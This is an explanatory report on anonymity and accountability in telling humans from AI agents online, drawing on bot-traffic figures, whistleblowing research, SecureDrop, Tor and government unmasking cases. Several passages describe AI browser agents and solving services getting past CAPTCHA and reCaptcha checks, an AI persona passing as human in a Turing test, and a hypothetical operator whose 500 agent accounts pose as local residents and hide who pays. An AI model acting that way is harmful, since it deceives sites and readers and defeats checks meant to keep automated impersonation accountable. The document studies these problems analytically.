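# Anonymity and accountability in telling humans from AI agents online

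## What has to be told apart, and who learns what

Telling humans from AI agents online means establishing whether a person or software is behind a message, an account or a request to a website. An AI agent here is an AI system that takes actions online, such as browsing, posting or buying, with little step-by-step direction. When a web server receives a request from a network address and sends back a page, nothing in that exchange shows who or what made the request. Proposed solutions include labels on AI-generated content, identifiers for agents, and checks that users are human.

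All of these methods are meant to provide accountability, and most do so by creating a record. A site could use that record to block a fraudster, but an employer might also use it to find a whistleblower. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes anonymity as a founding principle of the internet that protects people under oppressive regimes but also shields those who use it to deceive. It warns that institutions may resort to invasive identity checks if AI-driven deception gets much worse.

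### Automated traffic and the failure of the old tests

Software now makes most requests for web pages. Thales (2026), a French technology group with a security business, attributed more than 53% of web traffic in 2025 to bots, up from 51% the year before. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, whose network serves millions of websites, put the share at 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026. The figures differ partly because no company sees the whole web and no standard measure exists. Cloudflare's *Worldwide Overview* counts requests for HTML pages, so a crawler that fetches ten thousand pages counts ten thousand times as much as a person who spends an hour on one page. The date when bots overtook humans is also uncertain. Press reports put it in June 2026, but Cloudflare's review of 2025, cited in *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), already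 attributed only 47% of HTML requests to humans.

These traffic figures are weak evidence of impersonation, and they don't show how many of the commenters in a thread are machines. Much of the traffic comes from crawlers that declare themselves, and about half of the crawling that Cloudflare measured in June (50.6%) gathered training data for AI models, according to PPC Land (2026). *Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online as Chrome Becomes Their Top Disguise* (Ticong, 2026) reports that malicious bots made up 40% of all traffic in the Thales count. Agents acting on someone's behalf made up only about 2% of the traffic that HUMAN Security observed, according to MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026). That share grew by 7,851% in a year, by the same firm's figures, and it is probably an undercount, since agents that imitate ordinary browsing often get past the filters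 used to count them.

The better evidence concerns the tests themselves. The usual test for two decades has been the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) built web pages protected by four widely used defences and tested seven commercial solving services and eight AI browser agents on them. The services got past the puzzle-based defences 100% of the time, at list prices between ten cents and five dollars per thousand puzzles. Their average success rate was only 23% against reCaptcha v3, a Google system that shows no puzzle and instead scores each session from 0 to 1.

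That lower figure is less reassuring than it looks, because Ousat and colleagues found that the score depended heavily on whether the browser had an established consumer Google account and a lasting browsing history. Once they supplied these, agents that had failed began to pass, with no retraining of the model. An attacker can acquire such accounts. A person who avoids Google, clears cookies or hides their IP address, however, starts to resemble a bot. Porcelli notes that sites most often challenge people who share an IP address, above all users of Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from. The replacement for the puzzle therefore relies on identity signals, and the people it disadvantages include those with the most reason to withhold them.

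Some puzzles still give agents trouble. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% on plain pages. When the test also required a plausible sequence of clicks and drags, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped to about 24%, and the top score was 45%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both, and the checks ran in a simulator, so the 45% reflects early 2026 and doesn't show the most that agents can achieve.

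Human readers cannot make up for the failed tests. Porcelli cites two experiments. In 2023, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman reported that 4,600 participants could not tell which self-presentations a language model had written. In a study published in 2026, Jones and Bergen ran a three-party Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and must pick the person. When the researchers had prompted the machine to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it 73% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so judges found the machine more convincing than the real people.

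### Four separate questions

"Is this a bot?" runs together at least four questions:

- Was this content machine-made?
- Is there a person behind this account?
- For whom does this agent act? (That person or organisation is the agent's principal.)
- Who is the speaker?

Answering one of these questions rarely answers another. *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* (Branum, 2026) reviews the available tools from the perspective of American free-speech law. A text classifier estimates whether words resemble model output, but even a perfect one would not show whether a person drafted, edited or adopted them. Nor would a watermark, which is a hidden pattern in generated content that a detector can find. A signed file history shows how someone made and changed a file, but not whether its claims are true. Mixed authorship makes a yes-or-no answer even less informative. Porcelli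 cites a count in which researchers classed roughly 35% of newly published websites as "AI-generated or AI-assisted" by mid-2025, and "assisted" can cover anything from a spelling correction to a full rewrite.

Proof that a person holds an account does not show who wrote its posts either. Someone can pass the check and paste in a chatbot's essay, and a script with no credential can post an essay that a person wrote. Identifying an agent's operator also does not reveal its principal. Under Web Bot Auth, a scheme in which automated clients sign their requests cryptographically, a site can confirm that a request came from, say, OpenAI's systems, but the scheme does not identify the user who gave the agent its task.

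Branum describes a campaign volunteer who sets an agent running with one instruction, to promote a candidate. Weeks later, the agent is drafting and posting its own advocacy. A machine wrote the posts, a human started the agent, and the volunteer's name might even be on the account. Even when all this is known, it is still open whether the volunteer is the speaker of a particular post they didn't write, select or read, and no detector or credential can settle that question.

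Separating these questions also helps match remedies to harms. Adler and colleagues distinguish sockpuppets (accounts presented as people who do not exist), bot attacks (networks of automated accounts that break a site's rules and return after suspension) and misleading agents (which misrepresent whose goals they serve). The relevant question for sockpuppets and bot attacks is whether distinct people are behind the accounts, while for misleading agents it is whom the agent acts for, and the public does not need a legal name in either case.

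Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) makes the more radical objection that a site should care about behaviour rather than whether a visitor is human, since some bots are welcome and some humans are not. This seems right for server load or scraping. It works less well for a public consultation, a petition or a product review, where readers treat the number of separate people who hold a view as information, so a thousand well-behaved comments from one source would still mislead them.

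### Two hypothetical users

Two invented people make the differences easier to see.

A hypothetical nurse works in a hospital whose managers have falsified safety records. The nurse writes an account of the falsification in their first language, has an AI tool translate it, and posts the translation on a public forum under a pseudonym.

The operator, also hypothetical, runs 500 agent accounts on a town's discussion forum. Each account poses as a local resident, with a name, a street and a set of opinions. The operator does not disclose who is paying.

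Neither the nurse nor the operator's agents have given a name, and a detector might flag the nurse's translated prose as readily as the agents' comments. A rule that demands real names or labels machine text therefore affects both users. But the nurse has one account and speaks for themselves, while the operator controls 500 accounts, run by agents that conceal their principal. A limit on accounts per person, or a duty to disclose an agent's principal, is aimed only at the operator. The operator could evade such a rule by paying real residents to lend their accounts, and the records needed to enforce it could still harm the nurse.

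### Anonymity, and from whom

The technical vocabulary owes much to Pfitzmann and Hansen's *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (2010). A speaker has *anonymity* when a given observer cannot pick them out from a set of possible speakers, called the *anonymity set*. In a later lexicon for internet engineers, Hansen and colleagues required that the set's members be indistinguishable to that observer.

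The set of possible authors depends on what the observer already knows. Suppose that 40 people had access to the falsified records. To a stranger on the forum, the author could be any of thousands of hospital workers. A manager who knows who had access can narrow the set to those 40, or to six if the post mentions a night when only six of them were working.

A *pseudonym* is a lasting name that links a speaker's acts to one another but not to a legal identity. Readers can judge the nurse by earlier posts, but a manager can also combine the clues in them. *Unlinkability* means that an observer cannot tell whether two acts came from the same person. In Lantern's summary of Pfitzmann and Hansen, two messages with *n* possible senders are unlinkable if the attacker's estimate of the probability that they share an author stays sufficiently close to 1/*n*. With 40 candidates, that is 2.5%. If a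 shared turn of phrase raises the manager's estimate to 60%, the messages are linked for practical purposes, even though the manager still doesn't know who wrote them.

*Accountability* is the ability to make someone answer for an act, by blocking, sanction or legal remedy. It need not involve a public name.

Six observers matter for any proposal to verify people or label their output. The table sets out what each might hold about the nurse.

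| Observer | What it might hold about the nurse |
|---|---|
| The public, including the hospital's managers | The posts, the pseudonym, the writing style, the times of posting |
| The site | All of that, plus the network address, browser details and any email or phone number from sign-up |
| The issuer, which checks a person once and signs a credential | Identity documents or a biometric scan from enrolment, and the date |
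| The AI provider | The original text, its translation, and any account or payment details |
| The state | Its own identity records, and whatever the law lets it demand from the others |
| Someone watching the network | Addresses, destinations, times and message sizes, but not the content of encrypted traffic |

The AI provider is a recent addition to the list. Translating the text hid the nurse's distinctive writing style from the managers, but it also gave the provider a copy of the original.

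Observers can also combine their records. Porcelli analyses a design in which an issuer checks a state identity credential and hands out anonymous tokens. The issuer uses a blind signature, which lets it sign a message that it cannot see or later recognise, so it cannot tell where anyone spends a token. But if the issuer and a site compare timestamps, a person who collected tokens a minute before an anonymous visit becomes a likely visitor. A state that runs the issuer learns who holds tokens and how often they renew them, but not what they read. A network observer can link visits by address regardless of the cryptography. The system's anonymity therefore depends on who is observing, and a claim that it "preserves anonymity" cannot be checked until someone names the observer.

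### Naming, limiting and remedy

People who call for accountability online may want any of three things. They may want speakers named, with a legal identity attached to what they said. They may want speakers limited in what they can do, such as how many accounts they open or how often they post. They may also want a remedy, so that someone who is harmed can have the harm stopped or repaired.

A site can impose some limits on bots without identifying them. *Anonymous Bot Authentication (2026)*, a draft internet standard, would let a site cap the number of requests from a single bot and set conditions for access without learning which bot it is dealing with. However, the site could not keep a deny list or audit a bot's behaviour. Cloudflare describes a similar gap in the anonymous tokens already in use. If a client receives 100 tokens and starts consuming too many resources after the first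 session or two, nobody can cancel the rest. Its engineers describe the general problem as having to choose two of "decentralized, anonymous, accountable", and say that no widely deployed system makes the same actor both anonymous and accountable. The lack of a widely deployed system does not prove the combination impossible. Porcelli points to Nymble, a research design from 2007 that could block misbehaving users without learning who they were.

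Limiting each person to one account would largely stop an operator from posing as 500 residents. A forum could enforce the limit by, for example, asking for a personhood credential, which proves that the holder is a real person and which each issuer gives only once per person. The operator would then have to post as one resident or recruit 499 accomplices, and nobody would have to publish the operator's name.

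Remedies are harder. If the nurse's post wrongly accuses a colleague, the site can remove the post, publish a correction or suspend the pseudonym without knowing who wrote it. But a court can't award damages without a defendant, so some authority must be able to link the pseudonym to a person. The nurse's safety then depends on who can obtain that person's identity and what they must prove first, and the hospital's lawyers will be among those who try.

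## What anonymity does for dissidents and whistleblowers

The hospital's lawyers have somebody to look for only if the nurse posts. Defenders of anonymity say that people in the nurse's position speak only because they can withhold their names. To test that claim, a researcher would have to compare what people said anonymously with what they would have said under their own names, which nobody can observe.

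Suppose 100 employees see falsified records. Ten report them to a hotline by name, fifteen report them anonymously, and 75 say nothing, some because they are afraid and others because they don't care. The hotline's log then holds 25 reports, 60% of them anonymous. It doesn't show whether the fifteen would still have reported if they had to give their names, or how many people stayed silent and why. Because deterred speech leaves no record, researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as how many people choose anonymity when a hotline offers it, or what happens to those who give their names.

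### Tips and hotlines

Tips uncover more workplace fraud than any other method. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), draws on members' descriptions of 2,402 cases they investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and internal audit, the next most common method, exposed 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Only 14% of tips were anonymous.

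Multiplying 14% by 43% gives a rough ceiling on what anonymity contributed, about 6% of all the cases. It is a ceiling because an audit or another witness would still have exposed some of those frauds if every anonymous tipster had stayed silent. However, it covers only detected frauds. It also leaves out people who gave an investigator their name on the understanding that their manager would never learn it. The examiners counted these people as named, even though they were anonymous to the manager they feared.

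Anonymity is far more common in reports to internal hotlines. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025 through the company's reporting software. At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another hotline provider, reports that 56% of its cases were anonymous.

The NAVEX median gives small and large firms equal weight. Counting every report equally instead, by weighting the anonymity rate for each type of complaint by that type's share of all reports, gives a different overall rate of roughly 28%. Anonymity also varies by channel, with median rates of 71% for web forms, 50% for telephone hotlines and 3% for other routes, which are mostly conversations in person. An employer that logs those conversations will therefore record a lower share of anonymous reports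 than one that doesn't.

Whether people report anonymously also depends on the subject. In 2025, people withheld their names in 54% of reports about human rights and 41% of those about bribery and corruption, up from 24% for bribery in 2022. The share was only 7% for reports about an imminent threat to people, animals or property, where the reporter presumably wants a call back. This is fairly good evidence that people value anonymity more when a subject is dangerous to them, but weak evidence that they would otherwise have stayed silent, since people who would have given their names will also choose anonymity if it has no downside.

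Reports seem to help the organisations that receive them. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed NAVEX data on nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), they described an earlier version of the work, in which a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements.

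The negative association between reports and lawsuits is informative because the two would rise together if both simply tracked misconduct. It doesn't establish cause, since a well-run company might both encourage complaints and stay out of court. Stubben and Welch counted named and anonymous reports together, so their result supports having a reporting system but doesn't show how much anonymity contributes. Of the reports, 54.9% concerned human resources matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only 0.7% concerned accounting.

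An internal whistleblowing channel can also exist mainly for show. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on systems that punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, as companies usually do in practice. According to the paper, such systems can make a company look compliant while misconduct is widespread.

### Retaliation and silence

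There is stronger evidence about what happens to people who report misconduct than about how much anonymity helps them. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, which has surveyed employees since 1994, questioned 75,495 of them in 42 countries for *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023). In the median country, 65% had seen misconduct in the past year, 72% of those had reported it, and 46% of those who reported it said they had suffered retaliation.

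The accounting firm EY's *Global Integrity Report* found that 16% of employees had faced or witnessed retaliation, compared with four in ten board members. The employee figure is much lower than ECI's, but it covers all employees, while ECI's covers only those who had reported something. Multiplying ECI's three percentages together gives about 22% of all employees. This is only an approximation, because the percentages are medians across countries, but it suggests that the two surveys' results differ less than their headline figures.

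Both rely on what employees perceive. According to NAVEX, employers upheld only 16% of the formal retaliation complaints they investigated in 2025, compared with a median of 44% for complaints overall. Some employees may have mistaken an ordinary bad review for retaliation. But the organisation investigating the complaint is also the one accused, so the low rate doesn't establish how much retaliation takes place.

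*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 well-known whistleblowers drawn at random from public lists, with cases dating from 1978 to 2020. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing harmed the career prospects of 43% to 57% (the ranges reflect gaps in the public record). Four of the 30 received death threats. At least 90% were employees of the organisation they exposed, which gives that organisation a short list of suspects from the start.

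Only 13% of these whistleblowers reported anonymously, which illustrates the selection problem. A list of notable whistleblowers mostly contains people whose names became public, and it leaves out those whose reports achieved nothing and those who kept quiet. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and warn against applying the 13% to whistleblowers in general. The same caution should apply to the retaliation rate they report, since a whistleblower who stayed hidden would have been harder to punish.

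Surveys of people who stayed silent come closest to filling the gap, but they disagree about how many people do so. Wetherell and Pendell, in *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*, give Gallup's estimate that 40% of employees who know of unethical behaviour report it. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025) puts the share at half, based on companies with formal ethics programmes, and ECI's figure is 72%. The surveys' questions differ too much to choose between these figures. ECI, for instance, asked about 26 specific kinds of misconduct, which may prompt people to recall minor incidents they mentioned to a supervisor.

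In the Ethisphere survey, 59% of respondents who would not report misconduct said they feared retaliation, according to Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. This is the most direct evidence that fear deters people from reporting. It is less clear that anonymity would remove this fear, because many of these employees probably had an anonymous hotline already. American law has required listed companies to provide one since 2002. Personnel Today's *Hotlines fail to quell concerns over whistleblowing at global businesses* reports that 54% of people in the EY survey who had used a hotline at a large organisation had faced pressure not to.

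### How a newsroom drop system works

A nurse who distrusts the hospital's hotline might go to a newspaper. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported to someone outside the organisation, and more than 80% made their last report to an outsider.

Dozens of news organisations receive documents through SecureDrop, open-source software that the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American non-profit, maintains. It relies on Tor, which hides a connection's origin by passing it through several volunteer-run computers. A typical submission has five steps:

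1. The nurse opens the Tor Browser and visits the newspaper's onion service, a site that people can reach only through Tor.
2. SecureDrop generates a random passphrase of several words, called a codename. It asks for no name, email address or phone number.
3. The nurse uploads the records. The newspaper's server encrypts them so that only the newsroom's private key can open them.
4. A journalist downloads the encrypted files. In the standard set-up, the journalist carries them on a USB stick to a computer that never connects to a network, which holds the key, and reads them there.
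5. The nurse comes back later, enters the codename and reads the journalist's reply.

The newsroom never learns the nurse's network address, and it refers to the nurse by a random label that differs from the codename. This protects the nurse from the newsroom's mistakes, a dishonest employee and anyone who breaks into its email. It also limits what a court can obtain, since the newspaper can't hand over an address it never recorded.

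The newsroom still receives the documents and anything hidden in them, such as an author's name in a file's properties. It also knows when they arrived and can see the nurse's phrasing in any message. If the nurse uses a hospital computer, the hospital's network staff may see a connection to Tor, though not which site it leads to. Publishing the records still points suspicion at the 40 people who had access to them.

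SecureDrop's design gives good reason to believe that it hides a source's identity from the newsroom. It is much less certain how much reporting the system makes possible, because newspapers seldom disclose which stories came through it, and no one can count the sources who would otherwise have used email or the post.

### Dissidents and Tor

People who criticise governments can face punishments much worse than dismissal. Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker with the Saudi Red Crescent, ran an anonymous satirical Twitter account. Saudi authorities arrested him in 2018, and in 2021 a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. In 2023 another Saudi court sentenced Muhammad al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death over posts and videos, though his accounts had only about ten followers. A court later replaced the death sentence with 30 years in prison.

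Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, found in its 2023 survey of internet freedom that people had faced legal consequences for online expression in 55 of the 70 countries it covered. In 41 countries, people had been physically attacked or killed over what they wrote online.

These records are strong evidence that speaking can be dangerous, but they can't show how well anonymity protects people, because a dissident who is never identified doesn't appear in a list of prisoners. Al-Sadhan's case shows that anonymity can fail. The public didn't know who ran his account, but his family believes that Saudi agents inside Twitter exposed him. In 2019, American prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with passing user data to Saudi Arabia.

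Tor use is a rough measure of demand for anonymity. *Tor, what is it good for?* (Jardine, 2016) compared political repression in 157 countries with the number of Tor connections per 100,000 internet users from 2011 to 2013. The relationship was U-shaped. Repression and freedom both drove Tor use most at their extremes, and countries in the middle used it less.

Jardine explains the curve by people's need for Tor and their opportunity to use it. In a highly repressive state, people need Tor to get around censorship and surveillance, even though the government may block it or punish its use. In a free country, few people need it for that purpose, but anyone can install it at almost no risk. People in partly repressive countries need Tor less than those in highly repressive states and have less opportunity to use it than those in free countries.

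The study tests the shape of the curve more directly than it tests the explanation. The data count connections, so one person can appear many times, and they don't record motives. Even so, Jardine's result supports the claim that repression drives some people to seek anonymity. It also means that many Tor users live in free countries, where their reasons may range from dislike of tracking to crime.

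*The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately in free countries* (Jardine, Lindner and Owenson, 2020) tried to separate harmful from beneficial use. The researchers collected data at the computers through which users enter Tor and estimated how many went on to onion services, which people disproportionately use for illicit purposes. On an average day in an average country, about 6.7% of users did so. The share was 7.8% in countries that Freedom House rates as free, 6.7% in partly free countries and 4.8% in countries rated not free. In *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*, Lindner infers that a higher share of users in repressive countries use Tor to reach the ordinary web.

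The harm within that small share is serious. Jardine cites a 2015 study by Owen and Savage in which more than 80% of visits to onion services went to child abuse sites. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* cites a 2013 analysis that found such material on 206 of 1,171 onion services (17.6%). These numbers are compatible with the 6.7% because they cover only onion services, which more than nine in ten Tor users don't visit on a given day.

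However, visits to onion services are an imperfect proxy for crime. They include visits by sources using SecureDrop and by readers of the BBC's Tor version, which Collier notes in *The Secret History of Tor* exists partly for people in authoritarian countries. The proxy also misses anyone who uses Tor to commit fraud or harass people on the ordinary web. The difference between free and unfree countries is only three percentage points, so such errors could matter.

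Ordinary Tor users in free countries may also protect dissidents elsewhere, because their traffic enlarges the crowd in which a dissident can hide. Jardine suggests that some people use Tor for that reason. A free country that discouraged its citizens from using Tor might reduce some crime at home but also make the network less useful to people abroad who depend on it.

### Chilling effects

Another way to look for missing speech is to study how people behaved after they suddenly learned that someone might be watching. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, that described the agency's mass surveillance of the internet. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined whether people then read less about terrorism on Wikipedia.

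Penney took 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism keywords on a monitoring list of the US Department of Homeland Security, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles received 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney analysed the 32 monthly totals with an interrupted time series, a method that fits one trend line before an event and another after it. In simplified form, the model is:

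views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after + β₃ × months after + error

Here "after" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards. The coefficient β₂ therefore measures a jump or drop in June 2013, and β₃ measures any change in the slope from then on. Separating the two matters because someone who only compared averages could mistake a long decline for the effect of the news.

With all the data included, views dropped by 995,085 a month at the break, more than 30% of the May total, and the trend didn't change significantly. Views spiked in November 2012 and July 2014, when fighting in Gaza sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas. After Penney removed that article's data, the immediate drop was just under 25%, and the trend changed from a gain of 41,421 views a month to a loss of 26,092. The sudden drop appears in both analyses, but the evidence for a lasting decline depends on whether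 the Hamas article is included.

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, praised the analysis as careful but noted that the figures covered only desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. That gradual shift could more easily explain a falling trend than an abrupt drop. Less sensitive articles provide a further check. According to The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds*, views of a group of "safer" articles about American security forces fell much less.

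Penney's study has other weaknesses. It had no true control group, because everyone heard the news at once, and its data count page loads rather than people. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 may have made interest in terrorism unusually high just before the break, which would exaggerate the fall. When 415 internet users rated how likely they would be to avoid these topics if they knew the government was monitoring them, the average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint.

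An earlier study by Marthews and Tucker, which Penney used as a model, found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5% after the same disclosures. Both studies found a drop, but the gap between 5% and 25% leaves its size very uncertain. They also measure reading, which exposes people less than publishing criticism does.

In an experiment also published in 2016, Elizabeth Stoycheff showed about 250 American adults an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State. Beforehand, she reminded some of them, chosen at random, that the government monitors online activity. Participants then said how willing they would be to comment on, share or like the post, and whether they thought most Americans agreed with them. The reminder made people less willing to speak when they believed their opinion was unpopular, especially if they considered the surveillance justified.

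Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the Wikipedia data. But the participants only predicted how they would respond to one post, and the effect depended on their other beliefs. The experiment was also set on Facebook, where people generally use their real names. It shows that some people hold back when they feel watched, but not how many would have spoken under a pseudonym. South Korea's law, which made a whole population use real names, came closer to testing that.

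### False reports, hostility and doubt

Anonymity can protect employees who invent charges against a manager as well as those who report real misconduct. Stubben and Welch mention that some managers fear employees who expect to be dismissed will file frivolous complaints to gain legal protection as whistleblowers. Those employees would eventually have to come forward to claim that protection, so this abuse doesn't depend on lasting anonymity. False accusations made out of spite do depend on it, because it keeps the accused from holding anyone responsible.

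In NAVEX's hotline data for 2025, the median organisation confirmed 34% of anonymous reports at least in part, compared with 50% of named ones. These figures exclude cases that closed for lack of information. Anonymous reports probably close that way more often, since investigators can't telephone the person who made them. If so, the true gap in usefulness is wider.

The other 66% may include true reports that investigators could not confirm because a crucial detail was missing, and reports from honest employees who misunderstood what they saw. No one has a good count of malicious reports. Part of the gap might close if more anonymous reporters answered investigators' questions. Hotline software lets them do this without giving a name, by logging back in much as a SecureDrop source does. At the median organisation, 31% of anonymous reporters returned in 2025, the highest rate in five years.

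Harassment is the more familiar harm of anonymity on public forums. *Deep Dive into Anonymity* (2018), a study of questions on Quora, reviews research in which anonymity makes people less inhibited. They discuss stigmatised subjects and disclose more about themselves, but they also become ruder or do things that are harmful or illegal. Because both effects have the same cause, a rule that removes anonymity to stop the abuse is likely to prevent some of the disclosure too.

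Dissidents can be targets of the abuse. *Social media users experience more political hostility* compares 30 countries and finds that online political hostility is worse in less democratic ones, where people are also more likely to regard online platforms as a source of liberation. The comparison doesn't show how much of the hostility comes from anonymous accounts, but it suggests that harassment and repression can occur in the same countries.

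Readers have reason to discount a speaker they can't identify. In a 2009 experiment on news stories, Miglena Sternadori and Esther Thorson found that unnamed sources made the stories less credible. A newspaper can offset some of that loss by checking the documents and putting its own reputation behind the story. The nurse's forum post has no editor, so readers have to judge it by the pseudonym's history and whatever evidence it includes. Details that would persuade them, such as a date, a ward or a copy of the record, would also help the managers work out who wrote it.

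## How anonymous speakers are identified

A manager could identify the poster from those details alone. The hospital could also try to get the forum's records, check who opened the falsified files, or have an AI system compare the post with what staff have written elsewhere. Rules that make people verify themselves or label their text would create more records that could be used in these searches.

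### Legal demands to platforms

A forum that never asks for a legal name still collects data that can lead to one. It usually has an email address, the times of each session and the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. An investigator can ask the internet provider which customer was using that IP address during a given session. A phone number or card payment can lead to a name in one step.

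In the United States, investigators usually obtain such records with a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence. Federal agencies can issue administrative subpoenas without a judge's approval, but they have to ask a court to enforce them if a company refuses. A prosecutor can instead use a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges. In practice prosecutors choose what to request, also without a judge reviewing it first, and secrecy rules make these subpoenas harder to contest. A private party such as the hospital has neither power, so it generally has to sue an unnamed defendant and persuade a court to allow a subpoena.

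Since 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has sent technology companies hundreds of administrative subpoenas about accounts that criticise or track Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), its agency for arresting and deporting migrants. Officials confirmed that Google, Meta and Reddit had complied with some of the subpoenas, according to a New York Times report summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026).

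On September 11, 2025, ICE subpoenaed Meta to find out who ran the Instagram and Facebook accounts of MontCo Community Watch, which documented immigration enforcement in Pennsylvania. Meta replied eight days later that ICE had no statutory authority to seek the records. But in October, Meta told the users it would comply unless they went to court within ten days, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They went to court with help from the American Civil Liberties Union, and ICE withdrew the subpoenas in January 2026. Someone who missed Meta's message or couldn't find a lawyer in time would presumably have lost their anonymity.

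EFF has also compiled a list of DHS demands to technology companies since 2025. Its 15 entries, some of which cover several accounts, ended as follows:

| Outcome | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DHS withdrew the demand | 8 | Meta accounts that documented immigration activity in Southern California |
| DHS withdrew it, and prosecutors obtained a grand jury subpoena | 2 | A Reddit user who posted about an ICE officer |
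| The company disclosed data | 3 | PayPal and Venmo, about a racial justice group in Minnesota |
| The user or company objected, with no final result listed | 2 | Google, about YouTube channels that covered a protest at a church |

DHS withdrew ten of the 15 demands, but that proportion doesn't reliably indicate a user's chances. These demands usually become public only when a user learns of one and fights it, or when a company reports it, so the list leaves out most of those that succeeded quietly. One of the three known disclosures concerned Amandla Thomas-Johnson, a student journalist who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest. The Intercept (2026) reported that ICE had asked Google to keep its demand for his data secret indefinitely. Thomas-Johnson, who believes ICE wanted the data so it could detain him, had already left the country.

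When the government withdraws a demand to identify a user, it leaves no ruling for the next user to cite. In April 2017, Twitter sued over a DHS demand to unmask @ALT_USCIS, an account critical of immigration policy, and DHS dropped the demand the next day. EFF wants companies to bring such challenges again, since few users have the money or knowledge to do it themselves.

The government may keep trying to identify a user after withdrawing a demand. In March 2026, DHS withdrew its demand for the Reddit user's identity after a court challenge. Prosecutors then obtained a grand jury subpoena for more data and told Reddit not to reveal that the subpoena existed, according to The Next Web's *A grand jury is trying to force Reddit to unmask a user*. In June, a federal court in Washington refused to quash the subpoena, according to the user's lawyers at the Civil Liberties Defense Center (CLDC,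 2026). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics* reports that in 37 years Bonnie Greenberg, a former prosecutor, had seen one person try to quash a grand jury subpoena, and that person lost.

The largest known case is now before the same court. Four anonymous users sued in November 2026 to stop what prosecutors call Investigation 18, in which the government has sent at least 35 grand jury subpoenas to companies including Bluesky, X and Meta. The ACLU calls the investigation retaliation for political speech (*Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online*, 2026). DHS denies trying to suppress speech and says ICE investigates credible threats to its staff (Robinson, *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury*, 2026). The judge will hear arguments on January 6, 2027.

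Some of the posts use violent language. ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026) quotes one plaintiff who wrote "Burn ICE to the ground" after a shooting. A court may have to decide whether such words are a threat or hyperbole, but a subpoena can reveal the speaker first, and the government will still know who wrote the words even if they turn out to be lawful.

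### Access logs and printer dots

An employer investigating a leak may be able to identify the source without the platform's help. In May 2017, Reality Winner, a contractor at a US intelligence agency's facility in Georgia, printed a top-secret report and mailed it to The Intercept, a news site. The FBI arrested her within a month.

The popular explanation is that printer tracking dots identified her. Many colour laser printers add a faint grid of tiny yellow dots to every page, which most people can't see without magnification or blue light. In 2005, EFF researchers decoded a pattern from a Xerox printer and found that the positions of the dots encoded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing.

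The arrest affidavit rests on other evidence. Garrick (2017), in *Criminal Complaint*, an FBI agent's sworn account, gives this sequence:

1. On May 30, the news outlet contacted the agency about a coming story and provided a copy of the report.
2. The agency saw that the pages seemed to have creases, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand.
3. Its records showed that six people had printed the report, including Winner.
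4. A search of the six people's desk computers found that only Winner had exchanged emails with the outlet.
5. On June 3, Winner admitted to Garrick that she had printed the report, removed it and mailed it.

BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept* reports that Winner had emailed to ask for a podcast transcript and received a confirmation. The emails were unrelated to the leak. The FBI's search warrant application also described how a reporter had tried to verify the report by sending a picture of it to another contractor. The reporter mentioned that the report was postmarked Augusta, Georgia, and the contractor told the agency.

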